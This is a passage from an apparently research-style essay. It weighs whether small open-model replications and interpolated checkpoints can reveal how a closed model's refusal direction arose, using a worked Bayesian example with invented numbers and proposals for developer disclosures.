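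W(s) ≈ W₀ + s × C

A developer who had kept only the first and last weights could look for a refusal direction in these estimated models. But the finding is about reasoning, and refusal could depend on the small part that the estimate leaves out. Testing the method first on an open model with real intermediate checkpoints would show whether it correctly identifies when the direction first appears.

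A successful prediction about the finished model is evidence of where its refusal mechanism came from only if the rival hypotheses predict something else. All three hypotheses predict that ablation reduces refusals, so confirming this would not help distinguish them. It would be more informative to find that the base model's harmfulness direction makes the assistant refuse, because that is less likely if post-training built the whole mechanism from scratch.

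### How doubt about transfer weakens a result

Let H be the claim that a particular closed model would have no refusal direction if its training data had contained no refusals. Suppose we initially give H a probability of 50% (all the numbers here are invented). Then a well-run set of small experiments finds that removing refusals from the training data eliminates the direction.

If small models were certain to behave like the closed one, this result might have a 90% chance when H is true and a 5% chance when H is false. The result would then multiply the odds of H by 0.90/0.05 = 18, raising its probability to 95%.

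Now suppose there is only a 30% chance that the small models are a reliable guide. In the other 70% of cases, whatever happens in small models is unrelated to H, and we give the result a 50% chance either way:

P(result if H is true) = 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.62

P(result if H is false) = 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.365

The evidence now multiplies the odds by only 0.62/0.365, or 1.7.

| Chance that small models are a reliable guide | Odds multiplied by | Probability of H afterwards |
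|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18 | 95% |
| 70% | 4.2 | 81% |
| 30% | 1.7 | 63% |
| 0% | 1 | 50% |

Running the small experiment with more seeds would barely raise the probability in the third row, because nearly all the remaining doubt is about the closed model. Even a perfect experiment, with 100% in place of the 90% and 0% in place of the 5%, would raise it only from 63% to 65%.

A fairly weak test on the closed model itself can add more evidence about H than any number of further small runs. Suppose the model's developer tests a prediction that is four times as likely to succeed if H is true as if H is false, and it succeeds. If this test is independent of the small experiments, the odds of H become 1.7 × 4 = 6.8, and its probability rises from 63% to 87%.

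### Should anyone rely on such stand-ins?

The best argument for small replications is that nothing else isolates a cause. A frontier model has only one training history, and its data, skills and rewards all change together. Even with every o3 checkpoint, a researcher couldn't determine what would have happened without the refusals. OpenAI evidently sees the value of controlled models, since it trained a matched pair to study its new safety method. Small experiments can also make training fully visible. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a model on chains of symbol rewrites. They know the whole pretraining distribution and can check every step the model writes, so they can investigate whether reinforcement learning creates new procedures or makes existing ones more common. An outsider studying a closed model can't even establish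 which procedures were in its pretraining text.

The best argument against small replications is that they differ from frontier models in systematic ways. A small run without heavy reinforcement learning will miss the effects of heavy reinforcement learning every time, so repeating it makes a wrong conclusion look more certain. Researchers can also explain away a failed replication, since they can usually find some difference between the stand-in and the frontier model to blame. A wrong conclusion could also leave a harmful trait in the frontier model. If a developer removed some class of text because a small model developed the trait only when trained on it, the frontier model might still learn the trait from another source, and the developer might have stopped looking for it.

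The case against using small replications to infer the history of a particular closed model is stronger at present. Extrapolating from Olmo 3 to o3 gave the wrong answer, although this is only one test and the result has several possible explanations. OpenAI's controlled pair was a better guide because it shared so much with the production models. Small replications are still better for refuting universal claims and for finding out which data can have an effect at all.

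Developers could narrow the gap without releasing weights or data. For each saved checkpoint of a frontier run, they could publish how well a refusal direction separates matched prompts, how much adding it changes refusals, and its cosine similarity with the final direction. A few dozen rows of numbers would be enough to check the predicted order of events. Outside researchers could write down their predictions before the developer releases the numbers.
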